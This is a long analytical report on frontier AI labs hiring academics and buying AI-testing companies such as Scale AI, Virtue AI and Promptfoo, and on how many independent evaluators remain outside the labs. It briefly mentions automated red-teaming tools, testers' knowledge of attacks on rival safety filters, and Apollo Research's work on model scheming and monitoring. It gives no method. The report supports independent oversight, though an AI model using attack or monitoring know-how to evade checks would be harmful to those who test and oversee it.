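Ai2 is recruiting new staff. Its *Young Investigator, Open Language Models for Biology* offers $159,650 for a postdoctoral researcher to adapt models such as OLMo to brain-cell data, initially on Alzheimer's disease. The successful applicant must be willing to release code, data and weights. Ai2's *Lead Technical Program Manager, Robotics* seeks a programme manager for Dieter Fox's robotics team, which has plans for 2027. The advertisements are evidence that Ai2 has money and intends to hire, but not that it has filled the posts, and neither job is a replacement for the leaders of OLMo. Ai2 has had difficulty replacing its chief executive.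 Hilf said in March that the board wanted someone with scientific depth, experience of running a nonprofit and a passion for open science, and admitted that this combination was rare. AI Engineer's profile still lists Clark as interim chief executive.

Some of the new money comes from Google, one of the companies that Ai2's models were supposed to offer an alternative to. In November Google gave Ai2 about $5 million, plus $1.8 million in cloud credits, to turn a Google weather model into an open tool for projecting the climate up to 50 years ahead, according to *Ai2 gets $5M from Google to turn AI weather model* (Bishop, 2026). The grant is a financial tie to a lab, although climate modelling has little to do with testing chatbots and the tool will be open. An institute whose main funder has become more selective will find such grants harder to refuse.

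### Professors who keep a university post

Farhadi, Hajishirzi and Krishna all formally kept their posts at the University of Washington. Fortune (2025) reported that before ChatGPT, the research arms of OpenAI, Google and Meta often let established academics keep part-time university appointments so that they could continue teaching and supervising. Anasse Bari of New York University told Fortune that this practice had declined because of the competition for talent, but other professors had noticed no change.

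The main alternative is a leave of absence, in which the professor works full-time for the lab and the university holds the post open. A rough count by The Atlantic in 2026 found at least 80 current or former professors at four leading AI companies, according to *AI加速了科学，也在掏空大学* (2026), an essay by the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿 on how AI is emptying universities. The count combines people on leave with people who resigned long ago, so it doesn't show how many will return.

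Individual cases suggest that academics who go to AI labs on leave often end up resigning from their universities. Ben Levinstein, a philosopher at the University of Illinois who works on decision theory and the philosophy of AI, went to Anthropic on leave. In March 2026 Leiter Reports' *Levinstein from Illinois/Urbana to Anthropic (!)* (2026) announced that he would leave the university that autumn and stay at the company. Joey Gonzalez, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told The Information that he expects most colleagues who have gone to labs on leave to do the same, according to 张's *美国顶尖教授批量离校加入OpenAI、Anthropic等AI巨头*. Gonzalez said that once he had a company's resources, he would find it really hard to go back to working with graduate students on very limited equipment. The available figures are consistent with his prediction, since about 70 per cent of American AI researchers who moved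 to companies were still at one five years later.

The same report names several people who moved in 2026. Rahul Jain of the University of Southern California joined Google DeepMind on leave in March. In July, Meta hired Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford and Bo Li of the University of Illinois, who also co-founded Virtue AI, a company that tests AI systems. *他们为什么都去了 AI Lab* (Wu, 2026) reports that Jelani Nelson stepped down as chair of Berkeley's electrical engineering and computer science department to begin a leave at Anthropic, where he joined the team that does the first and largest stage of model training.

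Labs recruit well beyond computer science. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a legal scholar who had co-led California's 2025 report on frontier AI policy, became director of a Stanford centre for the behavioural sciences in July 2026. By August he was leaving for Anthropic. Social Science Space's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that he was also taking leave from Stanford's law school and that the centre, which had had two interim directors since 2022, was looking for another successor. The centre wished him well and expected him to remain a contributor. Sarah Soule, who ran the centre until 2025 and is now dean of Stanford's business school, said "I worry" about losing faculty to the labs, according to The News International's *Stanford GSB dean admits 'I worry' about losing faculty to AI* (2026). Two of her professors, Andrew Hall and Chad Jones, were to be away that year.

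A professor's leave can be harder for a department to handle than a resignation. A resignation frees a salary and a post, so the department can start looking for someone else. During a leave, the department usually cannot make a permanent appointment, and it may wait two years to learn that the professor is not coming back. That delay affects how soon anyone replaces the work.

### Students, and the freedom to criticise

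When a professor leaves for an AI company, doctoral students feel the absence first. According to an essay by 爱范儿, some told The Atlantic that courses had suddenly stopped because the professor was on leave at an AI company. The essay adds that a student whose supervisor leaves also loses references, contacts and someone to hold the research group together. Occasionally students move with their supervisor. Geoffrey Hinton, whose work underlies much of modern AI, took two of his to Google in 2013. This solves the problem for those students, but the university loses them as well.

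Students do much of the work that outsiders depend on. One of Koyejo's doctoral students at Stanford developed Marin 32B, a well-regarded open model, before Koyejo left for Meta. When he left, it was unclear whether he would go on teaching. *Attention and money is all you need*, a study of American AI researchers, found that those who moved permanently from universities to companies wrote 65 per cent fewer papers a year on average. If a company keeps an evaluation method private, outsiders can't use it to test that company's models.

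Gonzalez also said that, ideally, professors would spend time in industry, learn things they could not have learned on campus, and bring them back to their students. This would be very valuable for evaluation, because someone who has seen how a lab trains and tests its models knows where to look for problems. But the benefit depends almost entirely on people coming back, and he doubts that they will.

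The effect on criticism is harder to document. Tenure protects a professor's university job if they publicly dispute a company's safety claims. It doesn't protect a second job at that company, where the professor will normally owe confidentiality and may own shares. A professor with a dual appointment can therefore keep the standing of an outside academic but have much less freedom to criticise the company. They may still be free to criticise other companies, though readers would have reason to discount what they said about a competitor.

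Economists are a useful comparison, because labs have been hiring them while the public worries about jobs. Pamela Mishkin led OpenAI's economic research for a time and left in May 2026. By July, she had told The Washington Post that the kind of internal data AI companies share is less useful for predicting job losses than outsiders may suppose (reprinted in Jewish World Review's *AI poaching*). A former employee would probably say this more readily than a current one, but one remark can't establish that, and she might have said the same while at OpenAI.

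Critics who stay at universities keep the freedom to speak but gradually know less about the labs' systems. In *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs* (Frazier, 2026), the legal scholar Kevin Frazier and the economist Bharat Chandar explain that they turned the labs down because they fear society will lose the expertise it needs to govern them. They note that people inside the labs use models months ahead of anything available to the public, and that OpenAI's agents were doing the equivalent of 3.1 days of work for each day of human labour. They are defending their choice, but the insiders' earlier access is also a reason to join a lab.

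### What the labs took

Computing power, or the money to buy it, was a factor in nearly all of the AI cases. Hilf said it was why Farhadi could not do his work at a nonprofit, and Gonzalez said it was why professors would not return. According to 爱范儿, Anca Dragan, a Berkeley professor who joined Google DeepMind, wanted the data, computing power and budget that safety research on frontier systems requires. Her case is the most relevant to evaluation because it suggests that some safety researchers leave universities to do the work that would make them useful there, since that work needs access a university cannot provide.

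The organisations all survived, and all said in much the same way that their mission was unchanged and their remaining team was strong. Those statements were true but incomplete. Each new employer can now decide what the researchers it hired do next, and may not keep them on the work that made it want to hire them. Google has dispersed even the team behind AlphaFold, the protein-structure system that led to a Nobel Prize. The Financial Times found that most of the original authors had received new assignments within the past year, and that nearly a quarter of the full-time core authors had left the company. Google replied that its scientists had broadened their work without changing direction.

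These moves removed very little evaluation work in the strict sense. Uber hired engineers who built vehicles. Microsoft hired people who built open models, which evaluators use, but Ai2's benchmark for scientific research agents and its other evaluation tools remained available. Nelson went to train models, and Levinstein is a philosopher. Dragan, Koyejo and Li are closer cases because their work included safety or testing, but their universities lost them as individuals. The Ai2 case is the only recent one here in which a lab hired most of a working group from a nonprofit or university. It supports a narrower worry than the loss of evaluators, which is that a lab can weaken outside testing by hiring the people who supplied the open systems on which others learned how to test, even if those people never tested the lab's own models.

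## What happens when a lab takes over a company that tests AI systems?

Ai2 built models that other people used for testing. Since 2025, labs have also taken over companies that sold testing or testing tools, often to many customers and sometimes to several competing labs. Once one lab owns or employs the testers, the other labs must decide whether to keep working with them, and everyone else must decide how much to trust their results about that lab.

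Suppose a company of twenty people tests unreleased chatbots for four labs and later publishes a ranking of the finished products. One of the labs hires the team. The other three now have reason to stop sending unreleased models, because a competitor would hold the testers' notes on their faults. The ranking can continue, since anyone can buy access to released models, but readers can't tell whether the new employer earned a first place, and the staff may find it awkward to publish a ranking that puts it last. A confidentiality agreement forbids the staff to hand over old reports, but someone who has spent a year breaking a rival's safety filters will still know which attacks usually work.

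The damage from an acquisition depends on what the tests were for. Much commercial testing helps a company check its own product. For example, a bank that builds a chatbot on a lab's model may test whether people can trick it into revealing account details, and keep the results private. Other testing holds a lab to account, because evaluators report how its model behaves to the public or a government even when the results are unfavorable. If a lab buys the company that supplies the bank's testing tool and closes it, the bank will pay for another tool because it still needs one. A public test may stop altogether, because it often has no paying customer to fund a replacement.

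### Meta and Scale AI

Meta's deal with Scale AI in June 2025 is the best evidence of how competitors react. Scale hires contractors to write and label the data that labs use to train models. It also did a good deal of evaluation, and its Safety, Evaluations and Alignment Lab (SEAL) ran public leaderboards. According to DeepLearning.AI's *Private Benchmarks for Fairer Tests*, at launch the leaderboards covered 11 models from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral and OpenAI, and tested coding, Spanish, following instructions and school mathematics. Scale kept the questions private, which makes it harder for a lab to train on them.

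Scale also worked with the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, to create Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026) explains that they wrote it because models were scoring above 90 per cent on popular older benchmarks. The Wikipedia article *Scale AI* credits the company with helping to develop three more benchmarks, including MASK, which tests honesty. In February 2025 Scale became an outside evaluator for the US AI Safety Institute, the predecessor of CAISI.

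Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49 per cent of Scale. The stake carries no voting power, according to Newsio's *Scale AI not winding down following Meta deal* (2025). Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, left to lead Meta's new superintelligence unit and took a small number of colleagues with him. Scale kept its name, its business and most of its staff, so this was at most a borderline whole-team acquisition. But in August, Business Insider's *Meta raids Google DeepMind and Scale AI for its all-star superintelligence team* (2025) reported that Meta had hired heavily from Scale for its safety and evaluations team. Meta therefore probably got more of Scale's evaluators over a few months than the announcement had implied.

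Scale immediately tried to reassure its customers. In *What Meta's Investment Means for Our Customers, Partners, and Contributors*, Lennon and Levinson (2025) promised on Scale's behalf that Meta would have no access to its internal systems or to other customers' confidential information. Wang kept a board seat (Fortune, 2025) but was to take no part in daily operations, and Scale's conflict-of-interest rules provided for recusal. Jason Droege, the interim chief executive, said Meta had "no preferential access" (Bloomberg, *Scale AI CEO Stresses Startup's Independence After Meta Deal*, 2025). These rules are sensible, but customers cannot easily check that a supplier is following them.

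Google had planned to spend about $200 million with Scale in 2025, according to Sacra's investor analysis, *Meta stake triggers Scale client exodus*. Within days of Meta's deal with Scale, Reuters reported that Google would cut ties. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, first signalled that OpenAI would keep working with Scale, saying "We don't want to ice the ecosystem". Days later, Metz (2025) reported in *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup's Meta deal* that OpenAI was phasing out the work. A spokesperson told Metz that OpenAI had started to do so before the deal because it needed more expertise than Scale could provide, and that Scale had met only a small fraction of its needs. Forbes had also reported that the work had been declining for months. Meta's stake probably explains Google's decision, but it may explain only the timing of OpenAI's.

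Customers that did not compete with Meta had less to fear. Verdict reported that Scale's clients in the US government and the self-driving industry would probably stay.

Garrett Lord, who runs a competing data company called Handshake, compared the labs to carmakers in an interview with TIME. Lord said Toyota would not want competitors "coming into your manufacturing plant" to see how it worked. Lord had a business incentive to exaggerate the danger, since demand for Handshake's services had "tripled overnight", and Scale complained that smaller competitors were spreading false claims. Google's reaction still suggests that the worry was real.

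Nearly all of this business was training data, so any effect on evaluation has to be inferred. A lab that won't let a supplier see its training data is unlikely to let that supplier see an unreleased model fail. Sacra lists safety data and scoring guides among the materials labs give companies like Scale. Losing labs' trust threatens public leaderboards much less, because Scale can test released models without it.

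### Scale's leaderboards since the deal

Scale has kept its leaderboards going since the deal. Its head of research counted 15 new benchmarks and more than 450 published evaluations in 2025, covering more than 50 models (Liu, 2025, *Introducing the 2025 SEAL Models of the Year Awards*). Those totals include the months before the deal. In late October 2026, the main page of Scale Labs, the company's evaluation site, had 19 leaderboards, with results for models as recent as GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon.

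Other researchers still use these results. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, takes its figures for EnigmaEval, a collection of difficult puzzles, directly from Scale's leaderboard. An error or bias at Scale would therefore reach readers who have never visited its site.

In October, Meta's own Muse models led at least five of the 19 leaderboards, as many as Anthropic's models did. The Muse models took all three top places in legal reasoning, financial reasoning and support for people in distress, but led none of the five software engineering leaderboards.

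Meta's models may be better at those tasks, so this pattern is not evidence of favouritism. But ownership makes the possibility of favouritism harder to dismiss. A computer can check an answer on a coding test by running the program, but on a test of legal reasoning, someone has to write down what a good answer contains. At Scale, people set these criteria and language models help to apply them. Meta is also a Scale customer, and if similar experts write Scale's training data and its test criteria, Meta's models could score well without anyone cheating.

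An outsider could check Scale's scoring for bias by running the same questions with a different scorer, but only for the question sets Scale has published. For the private ones, readers have to trust Scale. Private questions were a clear advantage when the main danger was that labs would train on them, and Scale still guards against that by featuring a model only the first time its developer encounters the questions. This rule does not address possible bias in Scale's own scoring, and Scale does not mention Meta's stake on the main leaderboard page, where readers would need to know about it.

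Humanity's Last Exam is better protected than most of these tests because the Center for AI Safety helped create it and Nature published a description of it in January 2026. Someone outside Scale therefore knows the questions well enough to object if the scores look wrong.

Few of the leaderboards measure dangers. Fortress, which covers risks to national security and public safety, was still on the main page in October. MASK was not, although Scale says it has more than 20 benchmarks and may keep that one elsewhere. Scale still does a considerable amount of evaluation work, but it no longer meets the AI Evaluator Forum's minimum of separate ownership when it tests Meta's models. When it tests other companies' models, it is half owned by one of their competitors.

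### Meta and Virtue AI

Virtue AI, a much smaller company, specialised in the security of AI systems. Its founders were the academics Bo Li, Dawn Song, Carlos Guestrin and Sanmi Koyejo. In April 2025 it had about 20 staff and $30 million in funding, and its customers included Uber and several frontier labs, according to Axios' *Virtue AI scores $30M funding to keep AI secure* (2025). One of its products, VirtueRed, automated red-teaming (deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses). SiliconANGLE (2025) described it as a way for businesses to test their own AI applications. Virtue also sold guardrails, which are filters that check a system's inputs and outputs while it runs.

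In June 2026 Meta hired Li, Song, Koyejo and members of their Virtue AI team. Axios' *Meta poaches Virtue AI bigwigs to boost security* reported that Li and Song would answer to Nat Friedman, an executive at Meta Superintelligence Labs, and Koyejo to the head of Meta's fundamental research lab. Meta did not disclose the terms. According to an internal memo, Meta had to keep its AI safe as it shipped products to billions of people and built more capable agents. Leiphone's *为什么是 Virtue AI？*, a Chinese account of the deal, reported that other companies had also expressed interest in buying Virtue.

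The arrangement lasted just over three months. *Meta parts ways with Virtue AI* (Gold, 2026) reported on 2 October that Meta was letting go of the employees it had hired from the company. Meta spokesperson Andy Stone attributed this to clashing work styles and said that Meta remained focused on safety.

Dismissing a team soon after competing for it is roughly what one would expect from a company hoarding talent. But an honest mistake would look the same from outside, and Stone explained the dismissal by saying that things had not gone as planned.

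Virtue had earlier worked with Anthropic, OpenAI and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency that houses CAISI. It is the closest real case to the invented company that tested four labs, since people who had worked with two labs went to a third. Gold reported no misuse of what they knew. Meta now faces the same difficulty, because it must rely on its former employees' discretion if they return to testing for its competitors. They would also have a conflict of interest if they evaluated Meta, because it recently dismissed them.

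Meta's decision makes these people available to other employers again, which is better for outside testing than if they had stayed. But it doesn't automatically restore Virtue to its state before June. Customers who signed up for a team led by its four founders had to continue without three of them, and frontier labs may hesitate to share their models again with people who have just worked for a rival.

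The public benchmarks the founders had worked on came from universities, not Virtue. Li, Song and Koyejo all co-wrote *DecodingTrust*, a 2023 benchmark that covers eight aspects of a model's trustworthiness, including toxicity, privacy and fairness. It combines existing tests with harder conditions, such as hostile instructions or misleading examples, to see whether a model that behaves well in ordinary use still does so under attack. *DecodingTrust* evaluated the versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 that OpenAI released in March 2023, and came with a published toolkit so that others could run the benchmark.

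DecodingTrust seems to have lapsed long before Meta hired anyone. Its leaderboard was still online in October 2025, but AI-Secure, the research group that runs it, had last updated it on 22 November 2024. According to the ecosyste.ms index entry *A Comprehensive Assessment of Trustworthiness in GPT Models*, which has data up to that same month, the code last changed on 16 September 2024. Academic benchmarks often lapse once the paper is out and the students who ran the tests have moved on. Meta's hiring did not cause the lapse, though it may have made a revival less likely.

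Song's team at Berkeley also had a much newer benchmark, Agents' Last Exam, which tests whether AI agents can do economically valuable work in many fields. It therefore measures usefulness more than safety. The team had used it to evaluate Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, among other systems, according to 机器之心's *计算机安全第一人宋晓冬，加入Meta*, a Chinese report on Song's appointment as a vice-president at Meta. That evaluation came only weeks before Song's move. From then on, readers would have had reason to question any result that ranked a Meta model above Anthropic's or OpenAI's, even if Berkeley students had done all the testing.

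### Tools for testing one's own product

Promptfoo, Context.ai and Humanloop mainly served companies that build products on the labs' models. OpenAI (2026) announced on 9 March that it was acquiring Promptfoo, whose software automatically attacks a customer's AI application and reports weaknesses such as data leaks. OpenAI did not disclose the price, but a funding round the year before had valued Promptfoo at $119 million, according to Security Boulevard's *OpenAI Acquires Security Startup Promptfoo to Fortify AI Agents* (2026). Promptfoo's founders, Webster and D'Angelo, write in *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI* that the company grew to 23 people in about two years and had 130,000 active developers a month, with users at more than a quarter of the Fortune 500.

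Much of Promptfoo's software is open source, so outsiders can read, run and adapt it. OpenAI planned to build the technology into Frontier, its platform for business agents, and promised to continue the open-source project. Webster and D'Angelo added that the tool would keep supporting "a diverse range of providers and models". Both announcements came before the sale closed. Neither specified how long the promise would hold or named anyone outside OpenAI who could enforce it.

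OpenAI could keep such a promise and still let the tool decline. It could leave the code public while its engineers put their best work into Frontier, or it could add support for its own new models at once and for competitors' models weeks later. How quickly the public version supports a competitor's new model, and whether OpenAI still accepts improvements from outside programmers, would be better evidence of whether the tool is being maintained than its licence. The right to copy the existing code and develop it themselves protects users more than the promise does, although someone would have to do that work if the tool declined.

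Context.ai had raised $3.5 million to build tools for evaluating models and analysing how people used them. OpenAI hired its team in April 2025. *OpenAI hires team behind GV-backed AI eval platform Context.ai* cites a message on the start-up's website saying that it planned to wind down its products. McKay's *OpenAI Acqui-hires Context.ai Team to Boost Model Evaluation Efforts* reports that the founders joined OpenAI to work on evaluations, so they stayed in the field but now work for a model developer. OpenAI declined to disclose the terms of the deal.

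Humanloop, a London start-up, sold a platform that companies, including the language-learning company Duolingo, used to manage the instructions they gave to AI models and evaluate the results. In August 2025 Anthropic hired its three founders and most of its team (Bellan, 2025, *Anthropic nabs Humanloop team as competition for enterprise AI talent heats up*). BusinessCloud quotes the founders' announcement that "the Humanloop team is joining Anthropic". Anthropic did not acquire the start-up's assets or intellectual property (Built In, *Anthropic Welcomes Humanloop Leadership and Talent to Its Team*), so it seems to have hired the team without licensing the technology, unlike in a licence-and-hire deal. The month before, Humanloop had told customers that it would cease operations and prepare for an acquisition (Sultanli, 2025, *The CEOs of the AI startup Humanloop have been transferred to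 Anthropic*).

Customers of Context.ai and Humanloop had to find another supplier, but this was probably only a nuisance, because many companies, including the labs, want to sell such tools. Anthropic launched a product for finding security flaws in code in February 2026, and OpenAI widened access to a similar one on the day it announced the Promptfoo deal, according to The Next Web's *The open-source AI red-teaming tool used by Fortune 500 companies*.

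A business that used OpenAI's testing tools to choose between OpenAI's models and Anthropic's would rely on one of the sellers for the comparison. But it could try a second tool, and it would probably notice if its chatbot started to misbehave. Members of the public who want to know whether a new model could help someone build a weapon can't run a second test or find out from their own use of the model.

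These deals still have a downside for the public. Promptfoo's tool can test any model, so a student or journalist could use it to examine a lab's latest release, and it would be a real loss if that became harder. Independent evaluators would also want to hire people who can automate attacks on AI systems, as these teams can. But the three companies mostly helped businesses check their own products, so these deals are weak evidence that labs are buying up the organisations that hold them to account. Scale and Virtue are better evidence, because both had worked with competing labs and with the US government.

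The table lists the five deals in order of date.

| Deal | Form | Evaluation work before | State of that work |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Context.ai, April 2025 | Acqui-hire; terms undisclosed | Evaluation and analytics tools for companies using AI models | Company planned to close its products; founders went to work on evaluations at OpenAI |
| Meta and Scale AI, June 2025 | Purchase of 49 per cent without votes; Meta hired the chief executive and some staff | Public leaderboards, joint benchmarks, testing for the US government | Leaderboards active in October 2026, with a competitor of most of the labs they rank as part-owner |
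| Anthropic and Humanloop, August 2025 | Hiring of the founders and most of the team; no purchase of assets | Platform for companies to evaluate their AI applications | Company told customers that it would cease operations |
| OpenAI and Promptfoo, March 2026 | Purchase of the company; price undisclosed | Open-source and commercial tools for attacking and testing AI applications | OpenAI planned to build the technology into Frontier and promised to continue the open-source project |
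| Meta and Virtue AI, June 2026 | Hiring of three founders and part of the team; terms undisclosed | Red-teaming for businesses; work with Anthropic, OpenAI and NIST | Meta dismissed the hires in October 2026; DecodingTrust, the founders' earlier public benchmark, had lapsed before the deal |

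## How many capable evaluators are left outside the labs?

When Meta hired Virtue AI's founders, the harm to outside testing depended partly on how many other people could do the same work. There is no census of AI evaluators, but economists have tracked AI researchers in general, and several evaluation organisations publish staff lists or reports on their hiring. These sources allow a rough estimate of how many evaluators work outside the labs and how easily others could join them.

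### Where AI researchers go

The best data on pay and job moves come from *Attention and money is all you need*, which links academic papers to US Census Bureau employment records for 42,000 AI researchers between 2001 and 2021. Many earlier studies tracked researchers only through their publications, so they lost track of people who stopped publishing after joining a company.

The share of these researchers who worked in industry rose from 48 per cent in 2001 to 68 per cent in 2019. In 2015 dollars, the threshold for the top 1 per cent of earners in industry rose from $595,000 in 2001 to $1.94 million in 2021, while the threshold at universities rose from $301,000 to $392,000. The gap grew from about $294,000 to about $1.5 million, and was probably wider because the records exclude unexercised stock options.

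Young researchers are the most likely to leave for industry. Among university AI researchers under 40, the share who moved to industry each year rose from about 4.4 per cent in 2010 to 6.6 per cent in 2021. After 2017, the growth was in moves to companies at least 20 years old with at least 1,000 employees. Part of that growth may be due to Google reaching the age threshold in 2018.

The finding that leavers write about 65 per cent fewer papers a year comes from a comparison with researchers who moved from one university to another. Both groups were willing to change jobs, so this comparison is fairer than one with people who stayed. It covers moves between 2004 and 2018. Three years after moving, the leavers' earnings had risen 63 per cent relative to the other group's, and their patents had increased more than sixfold.

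*The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers* (Miserocchi, Noray and Wu, 2026) covers more people and more countries. It matches about 150,000 people who published computer science papers from 2000 to 2023 with their online career profiles. Three years after finishing a PhD, 26 per cent of the 2005 cohort were on the tenure track, compared with 15 per cent of the 2020 cohort. The share working at Alphabet, Meta, Amazon, Apple, Microsoft or IBM rose from 5 to 11 per cent. The company figures exclude OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the labs that matter most here.

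Trends like these could mean that companies seek out the best researchers or that people who want company jobs publish more. To separate the two explanations, Miserocchi and colleagues used data from ICLR, a leading AI conference that releases referees' reports even on rejected papers. Luck plays a large part in decisions on borderline papers. In a 2014 experiment at NeurIPS, another conference, different editors handled the same papers, and the second editor rejected 60 per cent of those the first had accepted.

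About 18,000 authors submitted to ICLR for the first time between 2017 and 2020. Accepted authors differed from rejected ones, so Miserocchi and colleagues gave extra weight to rejected authors who resembled the accepted ones in referees' scores, age, education and job history. With this weighting, acceptance raised an author's chance of working at one of the six companies by about 3 percentage points after one year and by 4.5 to 6.7 points in the two years after that. The effect was largest among students and postdoctoral researchers, at 9.4 points by the third year, and was about 2 points among established academics.

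AI labs find people early, through their public work. A student who published a good method for testing AI systems at a conference would probably become more attractive to a lab and to METR or Apollo at the same time.

Miserocchi and colleagues also found that five years after researchers joined one of the six companies, their output of papers had fallen by 57 per cent relative to that of researchers who took tenure-track jobs, and their output of AI papers had fallen by 46 per cent. That would amount to roughly 1,050 fewer AI papers a year. The estimate is uncertain because the company recruits' output had been rising faster before they moved. If some of them published more in the hope of an offer, the later fall is exaggerated.

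Earlier work had partly different findings. Gofman and Jin (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship*, counted 211 AI professors who fully or partly left North American universities between 2004 and 2018, 149 for jobs in industry and 62 to found start-ups. Where departures of tenured professors were one standard deviation higher, nearly 5 per cent fewer of the students who graduated four to six years later went on to found AI companies. Departures one to three years before graduation had no clear effect, probably because students who had already enrolled had time to learn from the professor.

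The delay may well apply to evaluators too, although founding a company is not the same as testing a model. If it does, a professor's departure in 2026 would mainly affect people who graduate between 2030 and 2032, long after anyone would connect a shortage of evaluators with that departure. Gofman and Jin found no sign that the departures made it harder for a university to attract talented doctoral students.

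With the later data, attention shifted from professors to people at the start of their careers, and from start-ups to large companies. *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers* (Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that young, highly cited scholars at leading institutions were the most likely to move. It also found that the movers' research became less novel and had less impact. Miserocchi and colleagues disagree about impact, at least for AI. In their data, people who joined the six companies became more likely to write AI papers in the top tenth by citations, though less likely to write such papers in other areas of computer science. It is therefore fairly safe to say that researchers publish less after moving to industry, but not that their published work gets worse.

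None of these studies counts evaluators or records whether colleagues moved together. In a job-market paper, Boudou notes that companies sometimes recruit entire research teams from universities, but the studies above would record this as several separate moves. *Attention and money is all you need* treats nearly everyone outside a university as working in industry, so a Berkeley researcher who left for METR would appear as a loss to industry. Miserocchi and colleagues sort papers by type of conference, and the type closest to evaluation, "security, privacy and society", mixes cybersecurity with computational biology and data visualisation.

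The data also predate most of the deals in which labs took on whole teams. The Census records end in 2021, before ChatGPT, and the career profiles end in 2023. The trend has probably not reversed since. According to Boudou, the share of American computer science PhDs who enter industry rose from 33 per cent in 2003 to 70 per cent in 2023. But these studies describe the population from which evaluators come, and the number of evaluators outside the labs could grow even if that population shrank there.

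### Counting the evaluators

Apollo Research has left the clearest record of its size. It grew from 7 to 15 full-time staff in about eight months and was one year old in May 2024 (Apollo Research, 2024). It then hired five more in six months, according to its *18-month update* (2024). By July 2026, its *About Apollo* page listed about 37 people, 27 of them in technical jobs, so its staff had more than doubled in a little over two years.

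Apollo Research's evaluation work has probably grown more slowly than its staff. In *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026), the organisation said evaluations had become its "second priority", behind research on whether and how scheming will arise in future models. It reasoned that tests of today's models cannot show what the next generation will do. It had also formed a team to build its monitoring product, Watcher. Apollo had raised money from investors specifically for product work, so that side was likely to expand first.

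Apollo still calls its evaluation campaigns central and was hiring people to run them. Even so, its case shows why a staff list is an unreliable measure of evaluation capacity. An organisation can move people from testing to products or basic research without anybody leaving, and that change would not show up in a study of job moves.

METR listed 25 technical staff and 7 operations staff in late November 2026, in addition to its leaders and policy staff. The technical staff also develop new measurement methods and investigate incidents, so only some of them will be testing a particular model at any one time. There is no equally firm figure for 2024.

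UK AISI had more than 30 technical researchers by May 2024. It may well have many more now, but its current size, like those of CAISI and Transluce, is hard to establish from public documents. Of the five organisations, only Apollo has clearly grown since 2024. The evidence that the field as a whole is shrinking is no better than the evidence that it is growing, since none of the five is known to have lost staff overall.

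METR's 25 technical staff, Apollo's 27 and the 30 that UK AISI had in 2024 add up to 82. If UK AISI has grown, and if CAISI and Transluce have a few dozen technical people between them, the five organisations would have roughly 100 to 200 in total, though this range is a guess. It leaves out university groups and specialists such as SecureBio and Irregular, and it includes people who write software or study how models learn. The number who have led an assessment of an unreleased frontier model is surely much smaller, perhaps a few dozen. For comparison, *Attention and money is all you need* puts the number of AI researchers in American industry at about 18,000 for 2011 to 2021.

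These evaluators also sometimes test the same model. In late 2024, the UK institute and CAISI's predecessor jointly tested OpenAI's o1, and Apollo tested it as well. Groups that test the same model can catch each other's mistakes, but together they cover fewer models.

A thorough assessment also takes a lot of staff time. In November 2026 Apollo Research described a pilot with OpenAI in which six evaluators worked for four months across training, testing and the company's internal use of its models. That is two years of work for one person. To do the same once a year at each of five labs, Apollo would need ten full-time evaluators, more than a third of its technical staff. Apollo, which has 37 employees, could do that, but hardly for every major release.

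### Losing eight people from one team

The size of the pool changes from year to year in a simple way:

pool next year = pool this year − leavers + entrants

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 120 evaluators work outside the labs, 15 per cent of them leave each year, and 20 people join. The pool next year is 120 − 18 + 20 = 122. If a lab also hires a team of eight, the pool is 114 instead.

If the rates stay the same in later years, the shortfall of eight shrinks by 15 per cent a year, because a smaller pool has fewer people to lose, and it halves in a little over four years. A lasting rise in ordinary departures would reduce the pool far more. The pool eventually settles at the size where departures equal the 20 people who enter each year, which is about 133 if 15 per cent leave annually and 100 if 20 per cent do. So if headcount were all that mattered, critics of the labs would have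 more reason to worry about a steady loss of individuals than about the loss of a single team.

Headcount treats evaluators as interchangeable, though. Suppose the 120 work in fifteen teams of eight, each team runs a different test, and a full assessment takes at least six people. If eight teams lost one person each, all fifteen tests would continue, because those teams would still have seven members. But losing all eight members of the team that tests whether models could help someone build a biological weapon would stop that test.

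Recovery also takes longer when a whole team leaves. Suppose a recruit who joins seven experienced colleagues becomes fully useful after six months, while a new team needs eighteen months because it has no experienced colleagues to learn from. Replacing eight people from eight different teams then takes four person-years, and replacing one team of eight takes twelve. The closest real parallel is Ai2, where a few departures took away much of the experience behind its language models.

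The result depends on how many members each team can lose and still work. If every team had only six members, losing one person from each of eight teams would leave all eight too small to work, and losing one whole team would do less damage. A team's departure also matters much less if another group runs the same test. Real evaluation organisations are small enough that both team size and overlap in testing need checking case by case.

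The calculation also assumes that each team's losses are independent of the others', but shared funding can link them. METR lists UK AISI among its funders, and UK AISI hired Apollo in 2024 to build tests for deception. A UK government budget cut could therefore shrink all three organisations in the same year, even if the labs recruited none of their staff.

### Who could replace them

The field needs very few recruits compared with the number of people who could learn the work. American universities award about 4,000 PhDs a year in computer science and electrical engineering, according to Miserocchi and colleagues. The 20 entrants in the example would be one in 200 of those graduates, and evaluators do not necessarily need such a degree. Recruiting is harder when researchers move into industry, but this alone could not leave the field without candidates.

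New organisations and training have also made it easier to enter the field. Apollo, founded in 2023, published a beginner's guide to evaluations in its first year and mentored people in MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. In November 2024 UK AISI released dozens of evaluations for anyone to use and offered rewards for new ones. Newcomers can run and learn from these before joining any organisation. These resources produce more people who can run existing tests, but probably not many who can design new ones or defend a surprising result to the lab that built the model.

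Some evaluators come from the labs. Elizabeth Barnes worked at OpenAI before she founded METR, Tom Cunningham moved from OpenAI to METR's technical staff, and another recent recruit came from Anthropic. There seems to be no count of how many people move in either direction, so it is unclear whether evaluation groups gain as many people from the labs as they lose to them.

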